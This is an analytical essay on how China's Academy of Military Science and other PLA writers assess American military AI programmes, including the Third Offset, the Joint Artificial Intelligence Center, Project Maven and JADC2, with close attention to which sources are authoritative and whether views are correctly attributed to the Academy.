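# How China's Academy of Military Science reads American military AI programmes

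## The Academy of Military Science and its writings on the United States

The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the main research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its scholars write the PLA's internal guidance on how to fight, and they have long studied foreign wars, including American ones, for lessons. Since 2014, a series of American initiatives has given them new material on artificial intelligence (AI). That year the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia through new technology. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and a year later the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the forces. Two later efforts are JADC2, a concept for connecting every service's sensors and weapons in one network, and Replicator, which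 began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems quickly.

AMS scholars' views of these programmes matter because the Academy helps to decide how the PLA will fight. Identifying those views takes some care because few AMS texts are public, and foreign accounts often attribute to the Academy the opinions of people who work elsewhere.

### What the Academy is and whom it answers to

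AMS dates from 1958 and at first developed a Marxist military "science". Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, described its role and recent overhaul in China Brief's *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*. The Academy takes tasks from and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. Its core job is to write what Western militaries call doctrine, the guidelines for using forces at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. It also publishes the journal *China Military Science* and drafts China's defence white papers. It has graduate students, but the PLA's own National Defense University educates senior commanders.

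Before 2017 the people who wrote doctrine had little if any contact with the PLA's engineers. Reformers under Xi tried to fix this by moving six institutes from the PLA's former general departments into the Academy. The institutes covered medicine, systems engineering, chemical defence, defence engineering, military law and defence innovation. The Commission put an engineer in charge of the Academy, Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, who had run the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The reformers grouped the Academy's existing theory departments into a War Institute and a Military Political Work Institute. They also lowered the Academy's bureaucratic grade by one step, but it still reported directly to the Commission.

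Of the Academy's institutes, the innovation institute matters most for AI. It has at least two English names, both translated from the same Chinese name. Wuthnow calls it the National Defense S&T Innovation Institute, while Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese defence technology, calls it the National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology in *Minds at War*. Kania lists research institutes inside it for uncrewed systems and AI, and for frontier fields such as biotechnology and quantum technology. The Academy's AI research centre works on deep learning and on combining human and machine judgement.

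Specialists on foreign militaries more likely work on the academy's theoretical side. The obvious places to look for them are the War Institute, which absorbed the old theoretical departments, and the Military Science Information Center, a separate research centre in the new structure. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the two divide the work.

It is also unclear how closely theorists and engineers work together. AMS staff told Wuthnow that scholars still worked largely within their own communities, at various sites in and outside Beijing, and he found few examples of institutes cooperating. That was only about two years after the reform, and cooperation may have improved since. Still, "a researcher at AMS" might study American campaigns or write drone software, and the two may never have discussed their work with each other.

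### Informatization and intelligentization

PLA writers, including those at AMS, divide military modernization into stages. Stokes (2024) explained these stages in simple terms to a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment, informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS, and intelligentization means building AI and other new technologies into the joint force.

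One example of informatization is a ship that fixes its position by satellite and sends a target's coordinates to a missile battery on shore. The data move quickly, but people still work out what they mean. An example of intelligentization appears in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (on how intelligent warfare changes military thinking), a November *PLA Daily* theory article by 张 and 孟 (2026). It describes software that sifts more communications data than any human staff could read in time and extracts an opponent's characteristic way of issuing orders. In the article, the machine does the quantitative work and the commander judges what matters.

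In *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (on a Chinese path for AI innovation), an interview by 李, 李 and 程 (2026) that *PLA Daily* ran in July 2026, AMS researcher Zhang Shuangxi drew the same distinction with a civilian example. Zhang said that older computers could only store and transmit weather data, so researchers did the analysis by hand and a single forecast took a very long time. Zhang contrasted this with AI systems, which perceive, decide and act by themselves. This oversimplifies the history, since computers were calculating forecasts in the 1950s, but it is a useful guide to what an AMS researcher means by "AI".

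"Intelligentization" also covers much more than AI. Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, in China Brief, lists robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons under the term, so a PLA author who praises or fears American "intelligentization" may mean more than algorithms. The three stages also overlap. Stokes notes that in 2020 Beijing set the goal of advancing all of them together by 2027. Some of the urgency comes from the fear of a generational gap, a difference in technology so large that the weaker side fights with the methods of an earlier era.

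### Which texts carry authority

The texts that bind PLA officers are mostly unavailable to outsiders, who rely on related material instead. In recent years Beijing has not published its military strategic guidelines, which function as China's military strategy, and Wuthnow expects the newest doctrinal regulations to stay classified too.

The PLA's official dictionary of military terms is close to an official ruling on terminology. In 2026 the PLA began issuing a new edition to the whole force, replacing the one from 2011. According to *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (康 and 贾, 2026), a news report on the new edition, more than 80 per cent of the content is new, and AMS experts helped to compile it. First-time entries include bionic robot technology and saturation attacks by uncrewed swarms. An entry is good evidence that the PLA has settled on a concept, but not of what anyone thinks about the Pentagon.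 An AMS expert who worked on the dictionary said in the report that it met the basic needs of joint operations under future *informatized* conditions, still using the older term after years of official talk about intelligentization.

Peter Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, relays a test from the American research organisation CNA for whether a doctrinal book is authoritative. Such a book probably has chief editors and an editorial committee instead of individual authors, and its editors have coordinated the text across the relevant PLA departments. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook on planning and conducting war at the highest level, fits that description. Thirty-five AMS researchers produced its 2013 edition. In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, published by War on the Rocks, Mattis contrasts it with *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book better known abroad, in which two colonels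 gave their own views on future war. Mattis thinks an analyst who prefers the colonels' book offers little insight into how the Chinese military has decided to fight.

These books are the most authoritative kind of AMS text, but even they are teaching materials rather than doctrine. Wuthnow argues in China Brief that they are valuable because their authors probably had access to classified guidelines and drew some of their judgements from them. A passage in such a book is therefore decent evidence of a considered institutional view. However, the 2013 edition does not help with American military AI, because it came out before any of the five programmes existed and contains almost nothing on AI or robotics in military strategy.

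The Academy's own journal, *China Military Science*, shows which ideas senior officers think are worth arguing for, but it is a poor guide to the Academy's position because outsiders also write for it. Bloomberg reported on a new issue in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, identifies the authors. In one article, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to work out the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article, on commanders and machines deciding together, came from scholars at that university and the National University of Defense Technology. Going by that summary, neither article came from AMS staff.

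*PLA Daily* reaches a far wider audience and is closer to the leadership, since it is the Central Military Commission's official newspaper. Nothing appears there without institutional authorization. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, therefore treats the newspaper as evidence of which positions the military has approved and kept repeating, but not of what individual officers privately believe. This argument relies mainly on repetition. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly kept final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander, and 153 in 2025, which is strong evidence of a settled line. A single signed article shows only that the editors found its view acceptable, and perhaps useful, on that day. The article by 张 and 孟 is of this kind, signed with two personal names, and nothing in the byline makes it an AMS text.

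Interviews rank lowest because the reporter picks the theme and the speaker simplifies for a general reader. The conversation with Zhang Shuangxi, for example, belongs to a feature on China's technological self-reliance, and the tone is celebratory throughout. It shows how an AMS researcher explains AI to soldiers and the public, but it would be a weak basis for any claim about policy. Seniority can change this ranking, since a serving AMS president speaking to a reporter might deserve more attention than an unknown major writing in the journal.

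None of these texts can establish what the PLA has put into service. Nouwens writes in NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot measure how far China's forces have adopted AI without systematic and reliable access to information. An author who urges the PLA to copy an American system may be describing a gap, or arguing for a project already under way in secret.

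### Whose opinion is it?

The most consequential misattribution involves *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title used by both AMS and the National Defense University. According to the list in China Brief, AMS published the 1987, 2001 and 2013 editions. The National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, then revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and again in August 2020. The 2020 book is therefore the university's, although online reference works sometimes list it as AMS's fourth edition. The university's deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, led the drafting team, and the US Air Force's translation, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, also names the university as the source.

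Wrongly crediting the National Defense University's 2020 revision of *Science of Military Strategy* to AMS matters more for AI than for most subjects. The revision has new passages on the rapid development of military intelligentization, and most of its chapters on the individual services now treat intelligentization as a requirement. A reader who credits it to AMS would wrongly conclude that the Academy has published a book-length official view of AI. PLA contacts suggested to Wuthnow that the university may now handle the strategic level while AMS concentrates on lower levels of warfare, in which case there may be no further AMS edition. The publisher's name is a quick way to tell the two institutions' books apart. Taiwan in Perspective (2015) lists the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* under Military Science Press, the Academy's own imprint. The other standard textbook, *The Science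 of Campaigns* (2006), came from National Defense University Press.

Confusion about which people speak for AMS is harder to clear up. Li Minghai, whose remarks on intelligent warfare sometimes circulate as AMS opinion, works at the National Defense University. Other supposed AMS views come from the National University of Defense Technology or from the arms industry. News reports add to the confusion by calling all of these people "Chinese military experts". Broad surveys also group the institutions together. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) draws its sample from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, so it is informative about the PLA at large but much less so about one academy. The distinction matters because these institutions have different jobs. A university that trains senior commanders has reason to stress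 what a commander must still decide, and a weapons company has products to sell. People also change jobs, as Yang Xuejun did, so an affiliation holds only for a particular text at a particular date.

He Lei, a retired lieutenant general whom Chinese media often quote on the United States, is a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Science (AMS). Yuan Yi and Chen Dongheng have both signed articles on AI and war as AMS researchers. *PLA Daily* identifies Zhang Shuangxi only as a researcher at "a certain institute" of AMS, so it is unclear whether Zhang is an engineer or studies foreign militaries.

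Among AMS scholars, Zhao Xiaozhuo wrote the early work that bears most directly on how the Academy sees the United States. In a December 2014 essay, which Wuthnow discusses in China Brief, Zhao praised the Prussian theorist Clausewitz for bringing Newtonian physics into military thought with the idea of a "center of gravity". Zhao also praised the US military for similarly working new technology into its doctrine, and credited that doctrine with guiding successful American operations over several decades. The Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy the same year.

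## The Third Offset Strategy and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

US defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset on 15 November 2014 at the Reagan National Defense Forum. According to *America's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Hagel promised new approaches to fighting, wargaming and military education, and admitted that the Pentagon no longer had some of the most advanced technology to itself.

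An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's advantage in something else, usually numbers. In *The Evolution of Offset Strategies of the United States*, Li (2016) traces the Third Offset Strategy to two earlier American attempts. The New Look of the 1950s relied on nuclear weapons. The Offset Strategy of the 1970s led to stealth, precision strike and battle networks, which connect sensors and commanders to weapons. By 2014 US officials worried that China and Russia were building good battle networks of their own, along with weapons that could keep American forces at a distance.

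Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary and a main architect of the Third Offset Strategy, looked to AI and autonomy to restore the American military lead. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) lists Work's building blocks for the strategy: learning machines, machines that help people decide and operate, combat teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons, all on one network. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) doubted that the United States would have a lasting advantage in AI and autonomy.

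The Trump administration stopped using the name "Third Offset" after 2017, though the Pentagon kept investing in the same technologies. The idea has continued outside government. *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), from the American non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, updates an offset proposal the group first released in 2022.

### A retired AMS officer's reading

The most detailed reading by someone with an AMS background is Fan Gaoyue's *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), a brief written in English for a University of California project with US Army research funding. Fan, a retired senior colonel, had been a director and chief specialist at the Academy but was by then a guest professor at Sichuan University, so the brief is a former insider's personal opinion, written for American readers.

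Fan reported that Chinese writers had published hundreds of papers on the strategy since 2014 and disagreed widely about its purpose. Some thought it was a trap to drag China and Russia into a military competition on American terms. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses, and still others took it at face value as a plan to strengthen America's technological lead. Fan cited two Chinese journals from 2015 for these opinions. One of them, *World Military Review*, came from a Department of Foreign Military Studies, probably the AMS department of that name. Fan did not say which opinion appeared in which journal, so this is poor evidence that AMS as an institution believed the strategy was a trap.

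Fan's own opinion was closest to the face-value reading. Fan thought the Americans were anxious about their relative economic decline, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia, and wanted to move the competition into fields where they had long-term advantages. Among those fields Fan listed fast-launch satellites, undersea drones, hypersonic aircraft, high-energy lasers, "smart weapons" and automated unmanned systems, but never mentioned artificial intelligence by name. The omission is striking in a brief from January 2017, since American accounts put AI at the centre of the strategy.

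Fan doubted that the Third Offset Strategy would work, mainly because conditions had changed since the Cold War. The earlier offsets had one clear target, the Soviet Union, while the third had to deal with both China and Russia. The American share of the world economy had fallen from about 34 per cent to 23 per cent, and automatic budget cuts threatened to take nearly $1 trillion from defence over ten years. Fan also thought that China and Russia had learned from the Soviet collapse, in which the second offset had played a part, and would not "follow the track of the overturned cart".

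One of Fan's comparisons weakens this argument. Fan wrote that the Soviet Union had roughly matched American science and technology, whereas China trailed in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors and was 20 to 30 years behind in core technologies such as semiconductors. If that was right, a strategy built on technological superiority should have been more likely to work against China than against the Soviet Union.

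Fan predicted that China would keep to its own national goals and use asymmetric methods to develop the technologies it needed most, rather than compete tit for tat. But Fan expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, all of which also appear in Fan's account of American plans. In practice, avoiding the trap seems to have meant spending more selectively in many of the same areas.

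Other Chinese writers had similar doubts about funding. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, cites two instructors at air force institutions who wrote in November 2014 that the plan would need broad support in Washington because of its cost. They also expected the United States to struggle to keep an edge when technology spread so easily. Hasik later raised a similar objection. Ye Jianjun, at a PLA academy of international relations, dismissed the initiative as "Cold War thinking". None of the writers whose affiliations Wood gives worked at AMS.

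### Why the PLA feared another generational gap

The PLA had reason to take the strategy seriously despite doubts about the American budget. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* describes a fear in the PLA of "another" generational gap. The earlier gap became clear in the Gulf War of 1991, which showed what precision weapons and networks could do, and the PLA then struggled for decades to catch up. It was still catching up when Hagel spoke. Wood pointed out in 2016 that older types such as the J-8 still dominated the Chinese air force, and that the J-20 stealth aircraft had only just entered low-rate production. A successful Third Offset would therefore have raised the standard again before China had met the previous one.

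This also explains why PLA writers described AI as an opportunity. They often use the image of overtaking on a bend, where a car that trails on the straight can pass when the road turns. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, applied the image to disruptive technology and warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania cites a June 2017 article by He Lei, then vice-president of AMS, for the aim of seizing the initiative in future warfare. But the article is about how China should build its own military theory, so it is weak evidence of what AMS thought about the Third Offset.

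The term remained in use after the Third Offset Strategy ended. A Taiwanese study, *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), still describes intelligentization as a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the generational gap.

### The AlphaGo workshop

Kania's source for the PLA's fear of a generational gap is the summary of a workshop on AlphaGo, not a study of the Third Offset. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go. By 2 April the editors of *China Military Science*, the AMS journal, had summarized a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Because the participants included leading thinkers from AMS, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology, the summary is good evidence of what interested the PLA's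 main institutions but poor evidence of any difference between AMS and the rest.

Kania (2017) explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that AlphaGo used one neural network, the policy network, to select moves and another, the value network, to evaluate board positions. AlphaGo learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against itself, and it found tactics that human players had not anticipated.

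After AlphaGo beat one of the best human Go players, PLA strategists concluded that machines might come to plan and decide in war as well. Go, like generalship, seemed to require weighing the whole position, planning ahead and anticipating an opponent. One Chinese commentary that Kania quotes compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. Yuan Yi of AMS asked in a January 2017 article whether AI would command future wars. Kania cites the article for the view that AlphaGo was a turning point because it showed that AI could handle analysis and strategy as complex as war requires.

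The inference from Go to war is the weak step in the argument. Both players in Go see the whole board, have the same kind of pieces and take turns under fixed rules, and the game ends with a clear winner. A computer can therefore reproduce the game perfectly, which is why AlphaGo could learn so much from playing itself. Nobody can reproduce a future war that way. An army struggles to assemble complete data even on its own forces, and it knows much less about the enemy's.

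Even a wargame, which greatly simplifies war, is much harder than Go. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two sides in a wargame are unequal, that chance affects the results, and that decisions carry high risks. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh, 2021) argues that AI has to prove itself in computer wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. Researchers worked towards that through real-time strategy games, and the program AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft, where opponents cannot see each other's full position. This showed that hidden information alone did not rule machines out, but it did not supply realistic data about a particular enemy.

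AlphaGo's victory better supports the more modest conclusion that software can be useful to an army's staff without commanding the army. Staff might use it to compare plans or to play the enemy in training. The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department took roughly this view in August 2016, when it cited the victory as proof of AI's potential in operational command, wargaming and decision support. PLA researchers pointed out the shortage of data, and according to Kania, Chinese experts still believed that the creative part of command could not be automated.

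### Did the Third Offset cause China's turn to military AI?

The Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset* makes a strong version of the claim on its introductory page, stating that China and Russia took note of the American policy and began focused research programmes in response. Kania argues more carefully in an essay for the Hoover Institution that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority the PLA gave to military innovation under Xi Jinping, and that American concepts "intensified" a modernization effort already under way. *Battlefield Singularity* adds that American initiatives influenced early PLA thinking about AI, but that the Chinese approach might diverge from them over time.

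There is decent evidence for this kind of influence. PLA researchers followed the Third Offset closely, and some of their work predates AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. About six weeks before the match, in January 2016, Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University published an article in *PLA Daily* on the coming "intelligentization military revolution", which Kania cites as an example of PLA attention to the Third Offset. PLA writers also adopted American distinctions, such as whether a human is "in the loop", approving each decision, or "on the loop", supervising a machine that acts by itself.

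But much of the Chinese effort is older than the Third Offset. A state research programme, the 863 Plan, was funding intelligent robotics and computing in the 1980s. Pang had been writing about intelligentized war since the early 2000s, and a team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology began working on smarter command systems in 2006. Xi called on the PLA to "vigorously advance military innovation" in August 2014, eleven weeks before Hagel's announcement. The PLA's American models also included older work. Its researchers closely studied Deep Green, a project from the 2000s in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to build software that could predict how a battle would develop and help a commander choose between plans.

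AlphaGo and national policy probably mattered more for the surge after 2016. Kania thinks AlphaGo helped prompt the government to back AI strongly, because it suggested that Western AI was superior. In July 2017 the State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with command decisions and defence equipment among the intended uses. That October Xi told the Party Congress to speed up military intelligentization. Economic ambition was a large part of this policy and would have given Beijing reasons to invest in AI even if the Pentagon had announced nothing. AlphaGo was still a foreign influence, since a foreign company made it and the PLA interpreted it as a sign of how warfare would change.

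China also influenced American strategy. Work and the analyst Greg Grant argued in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that China had an offset strategy of its own. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) noted that their argument recast the Third Offset as an attempt to disrupt a Chinese effort that went back about thirty years. Work had an interest in presenting the Third Offset as a response to China, but the chronology broadly supports him, since Chinese missiles were among the main reasons for Hagel's announcement.

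On this evidence, the Third Offset added urgency and some vocabulary to an effort China had already begun. Fan's brief supports this conclusion, because it shows that a former AMS specialist studied the strategy at length in 2017 without treating it as a plan about AI. PLA budget documents might show a larger effect, but they are not public.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 because the services had plenty of small AI projects but few tools that the whole force could use. The Center was to coordinate this work and build a shared platform of data and software. It also ran its own projects, such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, came from Project Maven. After the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, the JAIC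 helped put them into practice. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Center with its data office and other digital teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

No AMS text about the JAIC has turned up. The Academy's specialists on foreign militaries may well have written about it in internal studies, but the available texts are by other Chinese authors, and most concern American ambition more than the Center's work. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) found PLA authors citing the Center's creation and the Pentagon's AI strategy as proof that the US military wanted to dominate the field. They often cited the Third Offset as well, to show how far the PLA lagged. Dahm does not say where these authors worked, so their views cannot be taken as those of AMS.

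Civilian scholars have paid more attention to central coordination. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, describe how the Pentagon built an organization and management system around AI, and they expect other countries to make similar changes in response. *The Adjustment of U.S. Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a Chinese article from the same year, treats the Pentagon's decision to combine its AI, data and digital modernization strategies as a milestone. It presents the American experience as a reference for China's military intelligentization, but also warns of a fiercer arms race.

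Before the JAIC existed, the PLA had recognized a similar coordination problem, and Liu Guozhi was calling for unified standards and less duplication in joint military and civilian research. Kania warned in 2017 that the PLA's services might use the enthusiasm for AI to compete for money. AMS scholars would therefore have had practical reasons to study how the JAIC dealt with the American services, but it is unknown whether they studied this.

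There is even less on the JAIC's ethics work. The PLA writers in Dahm's survey insist that humans must keep the dominant role in war and warn against "the weaponization of humans", but they are setting out principles for the PLA rather than commenting on American rules. Kania found relatively little PLA discussion of the law and ethics of military AI in 2017, before the Pentagon adopted its AI ethics principles.

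Liu and Li list closer links between military and civilian industry among the Pentagon's main efforts. China was pursuing the same goal through military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. In the Hoover Institution essay, Kania traces that policy partly to China's history of state mobilization and partly to close study of American defence innovation. One result of the policy is a laboratory for intelligent command and control that the internet company Baidu runs with an institute of the state-owned defence group CETC.

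## Project Maven, JADC2 and Replicator

### Project Maven in 2026

Project Maven has outlived the JAIC. Robert Work started Maven in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team*. He called the Pentagon's progress in AI "tentative" and wanted the department to move much faster. The original drone-video software has since grown into a command platform, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up targeting.

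Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the American war with Iran. Pentagon staff now also use Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard plans to adopt the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

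In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a project a place in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, and so steadier funding. Chinese media reported the order at once. *美军“转正”美科技公司AI系统,专家解读*, a *Global Times* report on Maven's new status, traced the growth of Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of $1.3 billion a year later. The expert in the report, Liu Wei, a civilian at a Beijing university, described Maven as a command-and-control platform with many AI functions.

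### The *PLA Daily* article of October 2026

The fullest Chinese assessment of Maven is China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (on how Maven drives the US military's intelligent transformation), which *PLA Daily* published on 12 October 2026. Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, who wrote it, give no affiliation, so they can be identified only as *PLA Daily* writers. No AMS text about Maven has been found.

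Zhang and Li admire the way Maven combines tasks that different staffs used to do separately. If a satellite and a drone both detect a missile launcher, the software matches the two reports by time and place and puts one launcher on a shared map. Image recognition and a military language model identify it as a valuable target and rank the threat. Maven then suggests which unit should strike, taking into account the likely harm to civilians, and afterwards assesses the damage. In Zhang and Li's view, this closes the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. They conclude that Maven has grown from an experimental algorithm into permanent infrastructure for American joint command.

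The article supports this with examples from three conflicts but cites only unnamed foreign media. It reports that the Americans used Maven in Ukraine to find Russian artillery, supply hubs and command posts, passed the intelligence to their partners and improved the algorithms as they went. In Venezuela the system supposedly distinguished military from civilian targets in a crowded city and helped to coordinate special forces, aircraft and jamming. In Iran it screened more than a thousand key targets and cut the kill chain to minutes.

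American officials make larger claims about Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Zhang and Li's figure is far lower, perhaps because it comes from reports of the war's first days. Stanley also called the result "magic on the battlefield", which goes well beyond anything in the Chinese article. But Stanley runs the office responsible for the Pentagon's AI, and he did not say how many targets the forces would have hit without Maven or how often it was wrong, so the total is better evidence of the campaign's pace than of the software's contribution.

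The claim about minutes is harder to assess. The Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026) says Maven cut the kill chain from hours to *seconds*. An earlier article in PLA Daily (2021) lists how long one cycle of observing, deciding and acting took in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. If those numbers are right, American forces were completing the cycle in minutes more than 20 years before the war with Iran. The figures probably measure different things. A crew with a drone overhead could already strike one urgent target quickly in 2003, whereas Maven's advantage seems to be in handling hundreds of targets at once.

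Zhang and Li finish with Maven's weaknesses. Jamming, camouflage and city buildings make it less accurate at recognizing objects, which raises the risk of mistakes. It stores secret data centrally, so a breach could be very damaging. In intense fighting, it may slow decisions by producing more information than a commander can absorb. Allies' data laws also make intelligence sharing fragile, which matters because the Americans plan to extend Maven's use with NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

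Pentagon officials worry more about computing power and supplies. Mazol said that the military cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and needs secure ones of its own. Stanley doubted that American supply chains could support a campaign like the one in Iran for months or years. Zhang and Li mention neither problem. Their list concerns whether Maven would work against an enemy who fights back electronically, which the Iranian campaign may not have tested very hard.

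The article does not propose a Chinese response. A companion piece published the same day, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, 2026), on AI and the support of command, came closer. Li and Ji work at the National Defense University, not AMS. They see the US military moving from single algorithms to whole systems of AI agents, data platforms and large models, and note that an agent-based tool for searching public sources now feeds into Maven. They want data to flow faster and people and machines to work together better in command. They also warn that the speed of software multiplies the damage from a misjudgement, so human review and clear responsibility have to develop alongside it.

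### Algorithmic warfare

Work's 2017 memo put "algorithmic warfare" into the official name of the Maven team, and the phrase is now common in China too. In CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Ben Noon and Chris Bassler find that Chinese theorists use it for wars in which success depends on people and machines working together. They note the parallel with Work's language but caution that the Chinese writings are not authoritative. A related term, the "algorithm game", comes from Li Minghai of the National Defense University. In *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, Wang and Dotson (2019) connect it with the PLA's hope of using AI to keep control of a conflict once it has begun.

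AMS researchers were writing about similar ideas by then, though not necessarily under this name. The nearest example is a May 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Qiu Bin, Zhang Dequn and Wu Yongliang of the Academy's War Research Institute, which Solen summarizes in *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (2020). They named AI, computer networks and data handling as the key technologies for combining strengths across domains such as land, sea, space and cyberspace. They imagined small, dispersed units that would find each other through the network and combine their strengths without waiting for orders.

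Seven years later, Zhang and Li described Maven as a more centralized system that collects data from everywhere and gives commanders a picture and a set of options. The difference does not show that Chinese thinking has changed, because the AMS authors were describing an ideal and the *PLA Daily* writers were describing an existing product.

### JADC2: sound logic, doubtful execution

Maven is one part of a larger American project, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). CSIS's *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2* explains that JADC2 mostly ties together programmes the services run themselves: the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Army's Project Convergence. JADC2 will never be finished, because its software will always need updating.

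JADC2 has progressed slowly. In 2023 the Pentagon put another C, for "combined", in front of the name to include allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). In February 2024 officials announced a first milestone and presented it as a signal to Beijing (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). In October 2026 the Army and its Pacific partners were still only "moving closer" to having their data on a single screen (Williams, 2026, *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*).

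Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang of the AMS's War Research Institute published an assessment of JADC2 in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020. It focuses on "all-domain operations", the way of fighting that JADC2 is supposed to command. They trace this to a 2012 American idea that forces should coordinate across domains so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. They write that the Americans expected a strong opponent to challenge them in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum at once, and wanted a force that could still keep its freedom of action.

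Li and Zheng do not dispute this logic, and they take the American effort seriously. They describe a test in December 2019 in which Air Force and Navy fighters, a destroyer, Army rocket launchers and a radar shared a picture of the battlefield. They also report an American general's praise for an experimental Army unit that had turned the tide in at least ten exercises or wargames.

Their doubts are about execution. They argue that connecting the services' operations centres is hard, and that coordinating different organizations through a network in wartime is harder. The force would need the bandwidth to move a large volume of data and a way to tell what was true, since some of the data would be redundant or false. American commands were still organized around the individual services, which bought their equipment separately and would put their own needs first when money was short. Many Americans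 also undervalued "formless data and communications", in Solen's translation. The article ends with the question of whether all-domain operations could lead to total or nuclear war and open a "Pandora's box".

Much of this criticism was already familiar in Washington. Li and Zheng begin with a US Government Accountability Office report on problems in the Air Force programme and also cite a Congressional Research Service study. CSIS later found American experts worried about the same rivalry between services and difficulty in making systems work together. The article is therefore good evidence that AMS researchers read American oversight reports carefully, but weaker evidence that they spotted problems the Americans had missed.

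Another AMS group was more impressed. In December 2018 Chang Shujie, Zhang Shuangxi and Zhu Feng wrote about multi-domain operations, the US Army concept that preceded the all-domain version. They cited unnamed analysts who were astonished at how fast it had developed and expected it to "present a challenge" to China's security. Solen calls this an almost positive appraisal. Zhang Shuangxi is probably the AMS researcher who explained AI to *PLA Daily* in 2026, which would mean that at least one AMS scholar who speaks publicly about AI has also studied American operations.

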